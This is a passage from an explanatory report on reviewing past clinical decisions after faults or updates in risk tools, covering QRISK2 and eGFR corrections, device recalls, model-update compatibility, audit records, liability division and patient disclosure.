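If a patient had moved to another practice that used SystmOne, the new practice did the review. If the new practice used different software, the Health and Social Care Information Centre, then the NHS's data agency, traced the patient's current doctor and sent that doctor the patient's NHS number, old score and new score.

TPP could calculate the new score only from the records it held. If the patient had developed diabetes or started a statin since moving, the score might not reflect it. The current doctor would need to run the calculator again with up-to-date information.

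#### Patients already taking statins

For the third group, recalculating the score could not show whether the original was wrong. Suppose a woman originally scored 12%, started a statin and now scores 8%. The first score may have been too high, in which case she might never have needed the drug. Or it may have been right, and the new score is lower because the statin has reduced her cholesterol, which is one of the calculator's inputs.

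Her doctor would need to know what her cholesterol would be today without the statin, and nobody can measure that while she is taking it. A reading from before treatment would help, but it could be years out of date.

NHS England advised telling such patients that their correct untreated score was unknown. They could then choose to continue the statin or try stopping it. If they stopped, the doctor could repeat the score every year and offer the drug again if it rose above 10%.

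The published figures come from the start of the review. They show how many patients may have had a wrong score, but not how many changed treatment or had a heart attack that a statin might have prevented.

### Lost waiting time for kidney transplants

The American correction required working out what patients' scores should have been years earlier. Doctors usually judge kidney function from the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), the estimated rate at which the kidneys filter blood. They calculate it from the level of creatinine in the blood and a few other facts. From 1999, the standard equations also raised the result for Black patients, by 21% in an early version and 16% in a later one, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026).

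A patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to build up transplant waiting time when their eGFR falls to 20. Suppose a Black patient and a white patient both have an eGFR of 18 before any adjustment for race. The white patient's waiting time has started. The adjustment raises the Black patient's result by 21% to 21.8, so their waiting time will start only when the unadjusted figure falls to about 16.5. If eGFR falls by three points a year, the adjustment delays the start of the Black patient's waiting time by about 14 months.

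The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the US waiting list, banned the race-based equations in July 2022. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to check whether Black patients already on the list had lost waiting time. A hospital could backdate a patient's waiting time to an old test if the result was above 20 with the race adjustment and 20 or below without it.

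According to HealthDay (2026), 21,119 candidates had received extra time by June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years. The total was 51,061 years, which implies an average of about 2.4 years per candidate, so a minority gained much more than the median.

Researchers compared transplant rates before and after the policy began. Among Black candidates, the rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, then fell by 0.1 per 1,000 each month. Among other candidates, the rate did not clearly change when the policy began, but it then fell just as fast, so the later decline probably had a cause that affected all candidates. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* also reports that rates rose for Black patients whether they joined the list before or after starting dialysis.

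Other changes around January 2023 may have contributed to the increase, because the study was not a randomised trial. Donor kidneys are scarce, and moving one patient up the list moves others down. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that the overall transplant rate rose during the study, which may help explain why other patients' rate did not fall noticeably. Of the patients who received extra time, 7,484 had a transplant by June 2025, though some would have had one anyway.

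#### Missing laboratory records

Fewer than a third of Black candidates received any extra time. Some did not qualify because they learned they had kidney disease only when their kidneys failed. Others may have qualified but had no record to prove it.

Obayemi and colleagues looked at what happened to 274 Black patients whom the national system had identified as candidates for extra time at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago:

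| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received extra time | 109 |
| Hospital could not find the laboratory records needed | 104 |
| Already off the waiting list for other reasons | 26 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

Some of the 104 may never have had a blood test at the right time. Others may have had one at an emergency department, a family doctor's office or a commercial laboratory whose records the hospital could not see. Obayemi and colleagues also mention reports that some clinics had erased old race-based results. Erasing a misleading result can destroy the only evidence that a patient lost time, so it would be safer to keep it and mark it as superseded.

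At two other hospitals, 26% and 54% of patients received extra time. The difference may partly reflect how hard staff searched. Some hospitals contacted patients' earlier doctors or asked patients to look through their own papers, while others relied on the records they already had.

OPTN tightened the rules in September 2025. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) requires each hospital to have a written procedure that names the sources it will search, and to record what it finds. The hospital must assess every kidney candidate and, if it applies for extra time, tell the patient the outcome within ten business days of receiving it. Hospitals had until 11 September 2026 to notify patients who had joined the list since January 2024. Each hospital still chooses its own sources, so a narrow search could satisfy the rule.

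### What carries over to machine learning

Much of this work would be the same for a machine-learning tool. The hospital would still have to find the patients, put the most urgent first and trace those who had moved.

TPP could compare its faulty scores with those from a correctly installed QRISK2, and hospitals could remove the race adjustment from an old eGFR with simple arithmetic. Recalculation would be harder with a machine-learning model, because a hospital that replaces a faulty one gets another imperfect model. Suppose the old model put a patient's risk of sepsis at 6% and the new one puts it at 13%. The new model may be better on average and still be wrong about this patient. The difference is a reason for a clinician to check the record, but it does not prove that the old score was a mistake.

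If the tool is a language model, the hospital would also have to run each old case several times to separate the effect of the correction from random variation.

It may also be unclear when the problem began. A coding error starts when somebody installs the faulty software, but a model can become less accurate gradually as patients and treatments change. The hospital might have to work backwards through old cases to find when the model's performance became unacceptable.

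#### Reprocessing stored heart recordings

A recent American recall involved software that sorts heart recordings from Philips monitors that patients wear at home. Technicians review the sorted recordings and report important findings to the patient's doctor. From July 2022 to July 2024, one of the software's analysis steps was switched off, so some abnormal rhythms never reached a technician. The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* lists 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the problem.

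Philips still had the original recordings, so it could analyse them again. In December 2024 it gave doctors access to a website that listed their affected patients, where they could choose which patients' recordings, if any, Philips should reprocess. For each patient chosen, the doctor would receive either a summary of what had changed or a notice that nothing had. The summary is a good model for other look-backs because doctors don't have to compare two long reports to find the new abnormality.

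The weak point was that Philips left it to doctors to tell their patients about the problem. If a doctor had retired, missed the letter or chosen "none", a patient might never find out. Newly discovered urgent findings also went into the summary report, without the usual urgent notification. According to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), the company had to reach 41,282 customers, although the fault was in a single copy of the software.

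### When an update reclassifies unchanged patients

Replacing a tool can move a patient across an alert threshold even when neither the patient nor the data has changed. Suppose a hospital replaces a sepsis model that gives a lot of weight to a fast pulse with one that gives more weight to breathing. The predicted risk for a patient with a fast pulse and normal breathing drops from 12% to 7%, while the risk for a patient with the opposite pattern rises from 7% to 12%. If the threshold is 10%, the first patient's alert disappears and a new one appears for the second.

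An update can improve a tool, but it can also make what clinicians have learned about it wrong. If the old version was reliable for patients with pneumonia, doctors may keep trusting the tool for those patients after an update has made it worse for them. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) defines two measures of how much correct behaviour an update preserves.

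Backwards trust compatibility counts patients:

patients both versions classify correctly ÷ patients the old version classified correctly.

Rank-based compatibility counts pairs, each made up of one patient who develops the illness and one who does not. A version ranks the pair correctly if it gives the ill patient the higher risk:

pairs both versions rank correctly ÷ pairs the old version ranked correctly.

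Here is an example with four invented patients, two possible updates and an alert threshold of 10%:

| Patient | Develops sepsis? | Old version | Update X | Update Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Ben | No | 6% | 3% | 15% |
| Cara | Yes | 12% | 7% | 12% |
| Dev | Yes | 30% | 20% | 30% |

The old version classifies all four correctly. Update X misses Cara, and Update Y gives a false alarm for Ben. Each update keeps three of the four correct classifications, so its backwards trust compatibility is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75.

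The four pairs to rank are Ana and Cara, Ana and Dev, Ben and Cara, and Ben and Dev. The old version and Update X both rank all four correctly, so Update X has a rank-based compatibility of 1. Update Y wrongly puts Ben above Cara, so it scores 0.75.

The hospital can repair Update X by lowering the alert threshold to 5%, which restores all four classifications. Update Y needs a remedy other than a new threshold, because any threshold low enough to flag Cara also flags Ben.

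A more accurate update can still reverse many correct rankings. Suppose the old version ranks 80% of all pairs correctly and the new one 85%. In the worst case, all the new version's errors are on pairs that the old version ranked correctly. The update would then reverse nearly a fifth of the old version's correct rankings, and the rank-based compatibility would be (80 − 15) ÷ 80, or about 0.81.

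Ötles and colleagues tested whether including compatibility in a model's training could reduce such reversals. They used records of 8,577 intensive-care patients to train models that predicted death in hospital, and repeated the experiment 40 times. With ordinary updates, rank-based compatibility averaged 0.947, meaning the updated models lost about 5% of the original models' correct rankings. Compatibility rose to 0.966 with a version of the new method that gave it equal weight with accuracy. That version scored 0.009 lower on ranking patients correctly, a difference that could be due to chance.

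These were simple models, and no clinician used them. The study therefore does not show whether doctors would notice the difference or make better decisions because of it. Both measures also leave out patients whom the old version got wrong, so a hospital needs to check accuracy separately.

Staff also cannot tell from a high average which patients to see. To identify them, the hospital could run the old and new versions together on its current patients before the switch and list everyone whose score moves across the threshold. A clinician could then check those who move above it, perhaps over several hours so that the new alerts do not all arrive at once. Patients who move below it should not lose treatment automatically, since treatment may have lowered their scores.

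### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls give some idea of how often AI devices turn out to have faults. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues examined 950 devices that the FDA had cleared. Sixty of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. Of these, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, the kind most likely to cast doubt on earlier decisions. Companies began 43% of the recalls within a year of clearance, and 59% were still unresolved when the study ended.

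*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) were recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. Many clinicians could therefore have relied on a device for more than a year before its recall.

The studies differ in how clearly they link recalls to weak clinical evidence. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. Ren and colleagues estimated that the rate was 39% higher for devices with no information about clinical studies, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to about 3.5 times as high.

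Neither figure measures how often AI devices give wrong results. A fault leads to a recall only if somebody notices it, and Lee and colleagues left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls. If a maker corrects a model in a routine update, doctors may never learn that its earlier output was unreliable.

#### Do recall rules require a look-back?

US recall rules deal mainly with the product. A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must report the action to the FDA within ten working days. *§ 806.10 Reports of corrections and removals* (eCFR) requires the report to include the fault, known injuries, the number of devices and the customers who received them. It does not require the report to identify the patients whose care relied on the device or include a plan to review their treatment.

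Under eCFR's *§ 806.2 Definitions*, a company's correction of a device can include monitoring patients. But according to FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, a recall ends when the company has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the product. A hospital could install a corrected sepsis model, and the recall could end, without anyone following up on the patients the old model had scored.

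European practice comes closer to requiring a look-back. Makers can use a standard notice to warn clinicians about a faulty device, and the form has a field for whether they recommend reviewing patients' previous results. It is available from Slovakia's medicines regulator, ŠÚKL (2018). The accompanying *Questions and Answers to fill in the Field Safety Notice (FSN)* (ŠÚKL, 2018) gives the example of ill patients who will go untreated if nobody reviews their old test results. It also suggests forwarding the notice to organisations that have since taken over patients' care. But use of the form is voluntary, and the maker only recommends a review.

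American medical laboratories face a stricter rule. They regularly test control samples with known values to check that their equipment works. If a control fails, FindLaw's *§ 42.493.1282 Standard* requires the laboratory to evaluate all patient results from the failed run and all those since the last acceptable run. For example, if a lactate analyser passes on Monday morning and fails on Wednesday morning, the laboratory has to evaluate two days of results, whether or not anyone has reported harm.

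A hospital could adopt the same rule for its sepsis model. If it tested the model every month and the model failed the June test, it would review the scores since the May test. If it tested once a year, it might have to review a year of scores. The laboratory rule covers test results but not the treatment decisions that followed, so the hospital would still have to contact the clinicians responsible for the patients.

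### When new evidence changes a correct report

Some decisions, including some based on genetic tests, need to be reviewed even though nobody made a mistake and no software failed. Laboratories sort variants (differences in a person's DNA) into five classes: benign, likely benign, of uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic, meaning disease-causing. By convention, "likely pathogenic" means the laboratory is more than 90% certain the variant causes disease.

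Suppose that in 2022 a laboratory finds a rare variant in a woman's BRCA1 gene. Harmful variants in this gene greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The evidence gives this one a 50% chance of being harmful, so the laboratory reports it as uncertain. By 2026, researchers have found the variant in several families with these cancers, and the new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20. This raises the odds that the variant is harmful from 1:1 to 20:1, a probability of about 95%, and the laboratory reclassifies it as likely pathogenic. The 2022 report was still correct given the evidence available at the time.

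Uncertain variants more often turn out to be harmless than harmful. News that a variant is harmless can be urgent too, for instance if a woman is considering having her ovaries removed because the laboratory once called her variant likely pathogenic. If she has already had the operation, the new classification can still spare her relatives unnecessary treatment.

The QRISK2 review covered a fixed group of patients and had an end, but variant reclassification is open-ended because each new piece of evidence can affect a different group, sometimes years after the test. To find these patients, the laboratory needs a permanent link between each variant and everyone whose report contained it. It also needs a current contact for each patient, since the doctor who ordered the test may have retired. A patient's sister who has never been tested might need a test after the reclassification, but she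 will not appear in the laboratory's records.

If a hospital's tool still uses a 2022 copy of the variant database, rerunning it in 2026 will produce the same "uncertain" result, even if the variant has since been reclassified. The hospital has to update the database before rerunning the tool, then compare the new classifications with those in its patients' old reports.

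## Who answers for the decision, and what the record must show

A look-back, a complaint or a court case depends on records that staff and software made before anyone knew they would be needed. Dr B depended on the same kind of record at 20:40, when trying to work out why Dr A was content to observe. If the record doesn't show what each person knew and when, nobody can fairly decide who should have done what.

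### When a fact was true, written down and known

Suppose again that a nurse drew the blood for the lactate at 13:50. Pissarra and Souza propose storing four times for every piece of evidence: when the event happened, when somebody documented it, when it entered the system, and when the system first took account of it. The last is the system's awareness time. A doctor also has an awareness time, which may be later than the system's.

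| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13:50 | The nurse draws the blood, so the result describes the patient at this moment |
| 20:34 | The laboratory writes down the result |
| 20:40 | The result enters the hospital record, where the sepsis tool can use it |
| 20:52 | Dr B opens the result |

If the record kept only 13:50, Dr A would look careless, because the raised lactate would seem to have been available before the 14:00 signature. Keeping only 20:40 would suggest that the patient got worse in the evening. With all four times, a reviewer can see that the result took nearly seven hours to reach the record and that Dr B read it only 12 minutes later.

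The software has to store these times as the information arrives, because nobody can reliably work them out afterwards. Pissarra and Souza point out that a discharge summary about a patient's second day in hospital reads the same whether it arrived on day 3 or day 30.

Corrections can destroy this history. Suppose the laboratory rings at 22:15 to say that it mixed up two samples, and that the patient's lactate was 1.4, not 4.1. If the software overwrites the 4.1, a reviewer will see a doctor who gave antibiotics at 21:30 to a patient with a normal lactate. If it keeps the 4.1, marks it as retracted and links it to a new entry for the 1.4, the reviewer will see that Dr B acted sensibly on a wrong number. Dr B also gets a reason to reconsider the antibiotics. Pissarra and Souza would treat diagnoses the same way. "Viral illness" would stay in the record, marked as superseded, and an auditor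 could see how long it stood and which result led to the change.

Missing information needs the same care. A blank lactate field could mean that nobody ordered the test, that the laboratory has not reported the result, or that the result is in another hospital's system. The lactate could be abnormal in any of these cases. Depending on the reason, Dr B would order the test, ring the laboratory or ring the other hospital.

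Pissarra and Souza's company says that its evidence store is in use but that the part that would track belief about the patient is still in development. Their paper reports no test of either.

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that makes later edits easier to detect. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, a short code calculated from that entry's contents. If somebody changes an old entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The system also takes a hash of all the information available to it immediately before it proposed an action, so that a reviewer can check the proposal against the same information. Somebody with enough access could still tamper with the log by cutting off its end. Wu and colleagues demonstrated parts of the system on old patient records and have not tested it in live care.

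### Replaying the case

With awareness times, a reviewer can replay the case by choosing a moment and hiding everything that arrived later.

| Moment | On the screen or in the handoff | Available to a doctor who checked | Not yet knowable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00, Dr A | Fever, pulse of 100, cough, a 4% score | The score left out the lactate, and the blood sample was on its way | The lactate result |
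| 19:00, Dr B | A five-hour-old score, paracetamol at 18:00, no lactate result | Why the laboratory had not reported | The lactate result |
| 20:40, Dr B | A raised lactate from a 13:50 sample | Whether the patient was worse now | The blood culture result |

Most disputes will be about the third column. Holding doctors responsible only for what was on the screen would be too lenient, but including the fourth column would be unfair. In this replay, Dr A's decision at 14:00 was defensible because 4% was below the 10% treatment threshold used earlier. Letting five hours pass without ringing the laboratory is harder to defend.

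A replay shows what information was available, and software can log that Dr B opened the result at 20:52, but neither shows whether Dr B took it in. A reviewer who knows that the patient nearly died also can't forget it when looking at the information from 14:00. A hospital could reduce this problem by showing that information to a few doctors who do not know the outcome and asking what they would have done.

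A reviewer may also want to replay the software's part in the decision. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a system built for this purpose. At each step, Decision2Care gives a probability for every option, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions, whereas most language-model agents write out their reasoning as text. For example, it orders a test when the probability that the test is needed reaches 50%. It logs each question, the patient information it used, the probabilities and the rule.

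In one case, a patient without a gallbladder had upper abdominal pain. From the history alone, the system estimated an 89% probability of gallbladder inflammation and a 5% probability of a blood clot in the lung. The clot was the correct diagnosis, and its estimated probability rose to 45% after a scan of the abdomen and 96% after a scan of the chest. A reviewer can identify which result led to the diagnosis and remove it to see what diagnosis the system would have given without it.

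Bao and colleagues tested this kind of removal on whole groups of patients. Leaving out the results for two pancreatic enzymes lowered diagnostic accuracy for pancreatitis by 54 percentage points, while leaving out the scans or routine blood tests made no difference. They traced the decision in each of the four cases where the system was confident but wrong to a single imaging report.

The system diagnosed 86.5% of 546 past emergency admissions correctly, compared with 86.1% to 91.7% for three versions of a language-model agent. It took about two seconds per case, while the agent versions took more than 90 seconds, so rerunning a case several times is practical. No clinician used it to treat these patients. It can show what changed the software's answer, but the record also needs the doctor's reasons, because the system can't show why the doctor changed their mind.

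### What to keep

To make a replay possible, the record needs seven items for each signed decision that relied on a tool or rejected its output:

| Item | Entry for the 14:00 decision |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Vital signs with their times; lactate sample sent at 13:50, no result yet |
| Output | 4% risk of sepsis over the next 12 hours |
| Version | Sepsis tool version 2, with this hospital's settings |
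| Response | Dr A agreed, after seeing the score |
| Reason | Cough, sore throat and a partner with the same symptoms; early sepsis still possible |
| Trigger | A lactate above 2, falling blood pressure, fast breathing or confusion; otherwise a review at 21:00 |
| Owner | Dr A until 19:00, then Dr B |

As with the handoff, software can fill in part of the record. A hospital could store all of a patient's scores automatically and ask for a reason only when somebody signs a decision.

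When Dr B reopens the decision, the software should add a second entry with the same seven items, even if the plan does not change. Otherwise a reviewer the next day could not tell whether Dr B reconsidered the patient and chose to keep observing, or never looked.

As Pissarra and Souza argue, the output also needs a label showing what kind of claim it is, so that nobody mistakes a risk estimated from treated patients for the risk without treatment.

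Triggers can get lost if they are outside the hospital's own systems. Suppose Dr A types into a general AI assistant, "Tell Dr B if the lactate is above 2." That instruction is a trigger, but nobody has tested it and it may have no owner after 19:00. In their theoretical paper *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) use the term "rule debt" for the work of eventually finding such instructions, testing them and reconciling them with the organisation's official rules.

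Some doctors will object that a record this detailed gives a patient's lawyer more evidence to use against them. They might respond by writing less, or by writing mainly to protect themselves. But the same record is also Dr A's best evidence that the lactate result did not exist at 14:00.

### Who should do what, and when

A decision to observe can last all night, so one signature cannot settle who is responsible for it at every hour. No single law fully divides the duties. The division proposed below is based on who could know about a change and act on it.

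| Who | Duty | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Dr A | Judge soundly on what was known or easy to check, set triggers and chase results | Until Dr B accepts the patient |
| Dr B | Reassess the patient when a trigger occurs or a review is due | Until the next handoff |
| The hospital | Send results to somebody on duty, set thresholds and lockouts, monitor the tool and trace patients | While it uses the tool, and afterwards for patients already scored |
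| The developer | Correct faults and tell users which versions and dates they affect | As long as anyone may still rely on the output |

Dr A remains answerable for the hours from 14:00 to 19:00 after going home. Dr B becomes responsible for judging whether the patient still has a virus, but is not to blame for those earlier hours.

A hospital keeps its duties when it buys a service from another company. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that a task can move elsewhere without responsibility for it moving too. If a hospital pays an outside firm to watch for unanswered results with an AI agent, the hospital still has to answer for the results the agent misses.

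#### An alert after the shift ends

At 20:45 the software sends the lactate alert to Dr A, who ordered the test but went home at 19:15. Dr B is responsible for reassessing the patient but has not received the alert. The hospital is mainly at fault because it set up the software to notify the doctor who ordered the test instead of the doctor on duty.

If Dr A sees the message, it is reasonable to expect a quick call to the ward. The hospital can't rely on that, because Dr A may be asleep or driving.

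Now suppose no alert went out because Dr A's "no" at 14:05 had started a 12-hour lockout. The answer may have been right at the time, and the hospital set the length of the lockout. Dr A would share responsibility with the hospital if Dr A knew about the lockout and left it out of the handoff.

#### A result after discharge

Suppose instead that the patient felt better and went home the next day. At 03:30, thirty hours after Dr B took the blood cultures, one turns positive. Dr B is off duty, the patient is no longer on the ward's list, and the family doctor has a letter that says "cultures pending".

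The hospital should remain responsible for following up the culture until another named person or service accepts the task, and the family doctor has not accepted it. Dr B should have handed the follow-up to a role that somebody always fills, and the doctor who discharged the patient should have checked the phone number. Once the laboratory reaches a doctor on duty, that doctor has to decide whether the result could be contamination and, if not, ring the patient straight away.

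#### A fault found after the patient has moved

In June the developer discovers that the tool has been treating every missing lactate as normal. On the figures used earlier, the patient's risk at 14:00 without that error is 14.3%, not 4%, which is above the threshold for antibiotics. Dr A signed "observe" when a working tool would have supported treatment.

Dr A bears little responsibility if nothing on the screen revealed the assumption. The developer has to correct the fault and tell every hospital which versions and dates it affects. The first hospital has the list of patients and scores, but only the second knows this patient's current condition, so the first has to give the second the patient's name and get an acknowledgement. The NHS data agency did much the same when it traced QRISK2 patients who had changed practice.

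The hospital may share the blame if it could have found the fault earlier. Running a few patients' data through the tool with and without a lactate result would probably have revealed it.

### Which rules deal with reopening

Few of the rules in force in December 2026 deal with a decision that a clinician has already signed.

| Rule or guidance | Status | What it offers on reopening |
|---|---|---|
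| FDA guidance on decision-support software | In force, not binding | Nothing about revisiting a signed decision |
| Human oversight under the EU's AI Act | For medical devices, applies from August 2028 | A power to override or reverse an output, but no duty to look again |
| GMC guidance on consent | In force for UK doctors | A list of situations in which review is particularly important |
| Joint Commission guidance on AI | Voluntary for US hospitals | Monitoring of tools, not of individual decisions |

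The FDA guidance, dated 29 January 2026, counts a sepsis alarm as a medical device because it supports an urgent decision. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for a calculator that estimates the risk of future heart problems from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it will regulate the same calculator if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

The guidance also recommends that software keep its sources up to date and show the date or version of any clinical guideline it uses. This could help a doctor notice that an old recommendation is out of date. But the guidance is about products and does not cover when to review past decisions.

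The EU's AI Act comes closer, because Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) note in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* that Article 14 gives little detail on how to make this oversight effective. Dr B could set aside the 4%, but Article 14 would not prompt Dr B to do so at 20:40.

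Other articles cover some of the hospital's and developer's duties. Article 20 requires developers to correct a system that breaks the rules and to inform its users. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them and keep their automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum would be too short for many look-backs. The QRISK2 fault, for instance, went back seven years.

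Medical devices do not have to meet these requirements yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them. The requirements will now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. National Law Review confirms that these products include medical devices. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education have until 2 December 2027. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law's official text, attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

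The requirements could also shrink before they apply. The amended Act requires the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where medical device law and similar laws already give equal protection, so that the matching AI duties can be limited. This could affect the articles on oversight and on correcting faults, but not Article 26, which covers the hospital. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further by moving medical devices to another list in the Act, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). Only a few articles of the Act apply to products on that list, and Article 14 is not among them.

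Hospitals that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, although the amended Act does not require any particular level of knowledge.

The GMC's guidance, described at the start, is the most direct of the four and applies whether or not software helped with the decision. But it covers decisions that patients make with their doctors, so it doesn't specify who should watch for a laboratory result at night.

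In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published its guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance recommends that hospitals monitor their tools, report safety problems and tell patients when AI directly affects their care. A hospital could follow all of these recommendations and still have no procedure for Dr A's patient.

### Should the signing clinician be fully responsible?

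Many clinicians expect the law to hold whoever signs a decision responsible for all of it. In the research behind *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), NHS specialists in diabetes and obstetrics held mock consultations with actors while using several versions of a simulated AI tool. When asked afterwards who would be liable for harm, they said they would be. One compared AI with older tools and said, "you can't blame a tool for the decision you make."

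There are good reasons for this view. Unlike the software's developer, the doctor can examine the patient. Holding the doctor responsible also gives a patient with a complaint one person to approach. And a doctor who could blame the software might check its output less carefully.

The main argument against it is that responsibility should rest with whoever has control. Dr A did not choose the tool, set its threshold or decide how it would handle a missing lactate result. Lawton and colleagues warn that doctors could become "liability sinks", bearing the legal consequences of other people's choices.

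Giorgetti and colleagues give the example of a clinic that buys an accurate tool, perhaps for detecting sepsis, and asks its doctors to check the output instead of assessing patients fully. Because checking is quicker, the clinic gives each doctor more patients. The doctors soon have too little time to do anything but agree. They sign every decision, but the way the clinic has organized their work makes real checking almost impossible.

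Refusing to sign may work for such doctors in an extreme case, but a single junior doctor can rarely change a hospital's staffing at 20:40. Defenders of the simple view could more fairly reply that courts can already hold several parties liable. Giorgetti and colleagues accept this, but think the doctor could still bear more than a fair share of the liability. Lawton and colleagues add that a claim against the developer is difficult in the UK because the product liability rules date from the 1980s and fit AI poorly. The EU has updated its version, but the update does not apply in the UK.

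Sharing liability has problems too. The developer could blame the hospital's settings, the hospital could blame Dr A, and the patient could wait years for an answer. One solution is to separate the duty to answer the patient from the duty to pay. The patient would deal with one named person at the hospital, while the hospital, its insurers and the developer divided the cost according to who controlled what went wrong.

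Lawton and colleagues propose that developers share liability with clinicians, which they think would pressure developers to build safer tools. This effect is plausible, but neither paper tests it. The MPS Foundation, which paid for the research, belongs to an organisation that defends doctors against negligence claims, so it has an interest in who is held liable.

Until the law changes, Lawton and colleagues would allow AI tools to give clinicians information but not recommendations. The clinicians in the study generally preferred this too. This restriction might not protect Dr A, though, because a 4% risk counts as information but could sway Dr A towards "observe" almost as strongly as a recommendation would.

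Dividing responsibility by time, as in the table of duties, also handles reopening better than the simple view does. If signing at 14:00 made Dr A responsible for everything that followed from "observe", Dr A would answer for a result that arrived after the shift ended. If responsibility passed entirely to Dr B at 19:00, nobody would answer for the five hours without a lactate. Faults in the tool still need a separate rule, because no doctor on any shift could have found them.

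### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with an AI

In countries where juries decide negligence cases, a doctor's legal risk depends partly on how ordinary people see the use of AI. Real cases are slow and usually settle in private, so researchers have used invented cases to study these views.

In the first of two related studies, more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case. One version did not mention AI, and the other four varied what the AI had found and what participants learned about it.

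2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* summarises results in which participants were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality when the AI had found it. When the AI had missed it too, they were no less likely to side against the radiologist than when no AI was used. If people judged sepsis cases in the same way, the tool's low score would not help Dr A. But if the score rose to 14.3% at 20:45 and Dr B kept observing, the new score could count against Dr B.

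Participants were more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong. One of the error rates used was the false discovery rate, the share of the AI's warnings that turn out to be wrong. For the second Epic model, the figures given earlier imply a rate of about 95% to 97% for sepsis within 12 hours. A juror who knew this would have less reason to condemn a doctor for dismissing one alert. This is another reason to record the model's version and local performance.

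The second study, published in March 2026, tested whether the way a radiologist works with the AI affects blame. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI's warning, and in the other, the radiologist read it both before and after the warning. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice.

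Both radiologists reached the same wrong conclusion and the patient suffered the same brain damage, but there was more evidence that the second had considered the case. The extra reading and the order changed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. It suggests that a recorded second look could protect Dr B even if the plan stayed the same. The protection is limited, because more than half of the participants still blamed the radiologist who looked twice.

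The extra reading also takes time, as Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026). Another researcher, Grayson Baird, worries that doctors will agree with an AI mainly to protect themselves, and that patients will then have unnecessary tests. On Dr B's ward, that could mean antibiotics for patients who almost certainly have a virus.

These participants read short descriptions of a case, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence with each other. The studies also concerned scans, not a decision handed from one clinician to another overnight. Neither tested how people judge a doctor who ignored a late result, or one who gave harmful treatment because an AI recommended it.

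### What the patient should be told

Lawton and colleagues would let clinicians choose whether to tell patients that AI contributed to a decision. Doctors already use many tools without naming them, and a patient might worry if told that the doctor and the software disagreed. Lawton and colleagues also want regulators and hospitals to guide doctors on this choice and inform patients of their rights. The AI Act will require users of certain high-risk systems to tell people when AI helps make a decision about them. This duty covers the stand-alone uses listed in the Act, including emergency patient triage, but not medical devices in general.

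At 14:00 the patient benefits more from knowing how certain the diagnosis is than from knowing that software produced a score. Dr A could say that a virus is the most likely cause, that a blood test is still outstanding and that the patient should call a nurse if they feel confused or short of breath. A patient who knows about the outstanding test might ask about it at 17:00, nearly four hours before the result arrives.

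When Dr B reopens the decision, the patient needs to know what has changed. Dr B might say, "This afternoon we thought you had a virus. One of your blood tests has come back high, so I'd like to examine you again, and you may need antibiotics." This wording is honest about the change without suggesting that Dr A made a mistake, which Dr B may not yet be able to judge.

The case for discretion over whether to tell patients is much weaker once a fault in the tool has affected somebody's care. A patient whose corrected risk crosses the treatment threshold should hear about the fault even if they recovered, because it may explain what happened to them and they may want to complain. If the patient has died, the hospital should tell the family. A patient whose corrected score would not have changed their care may not need a letter.

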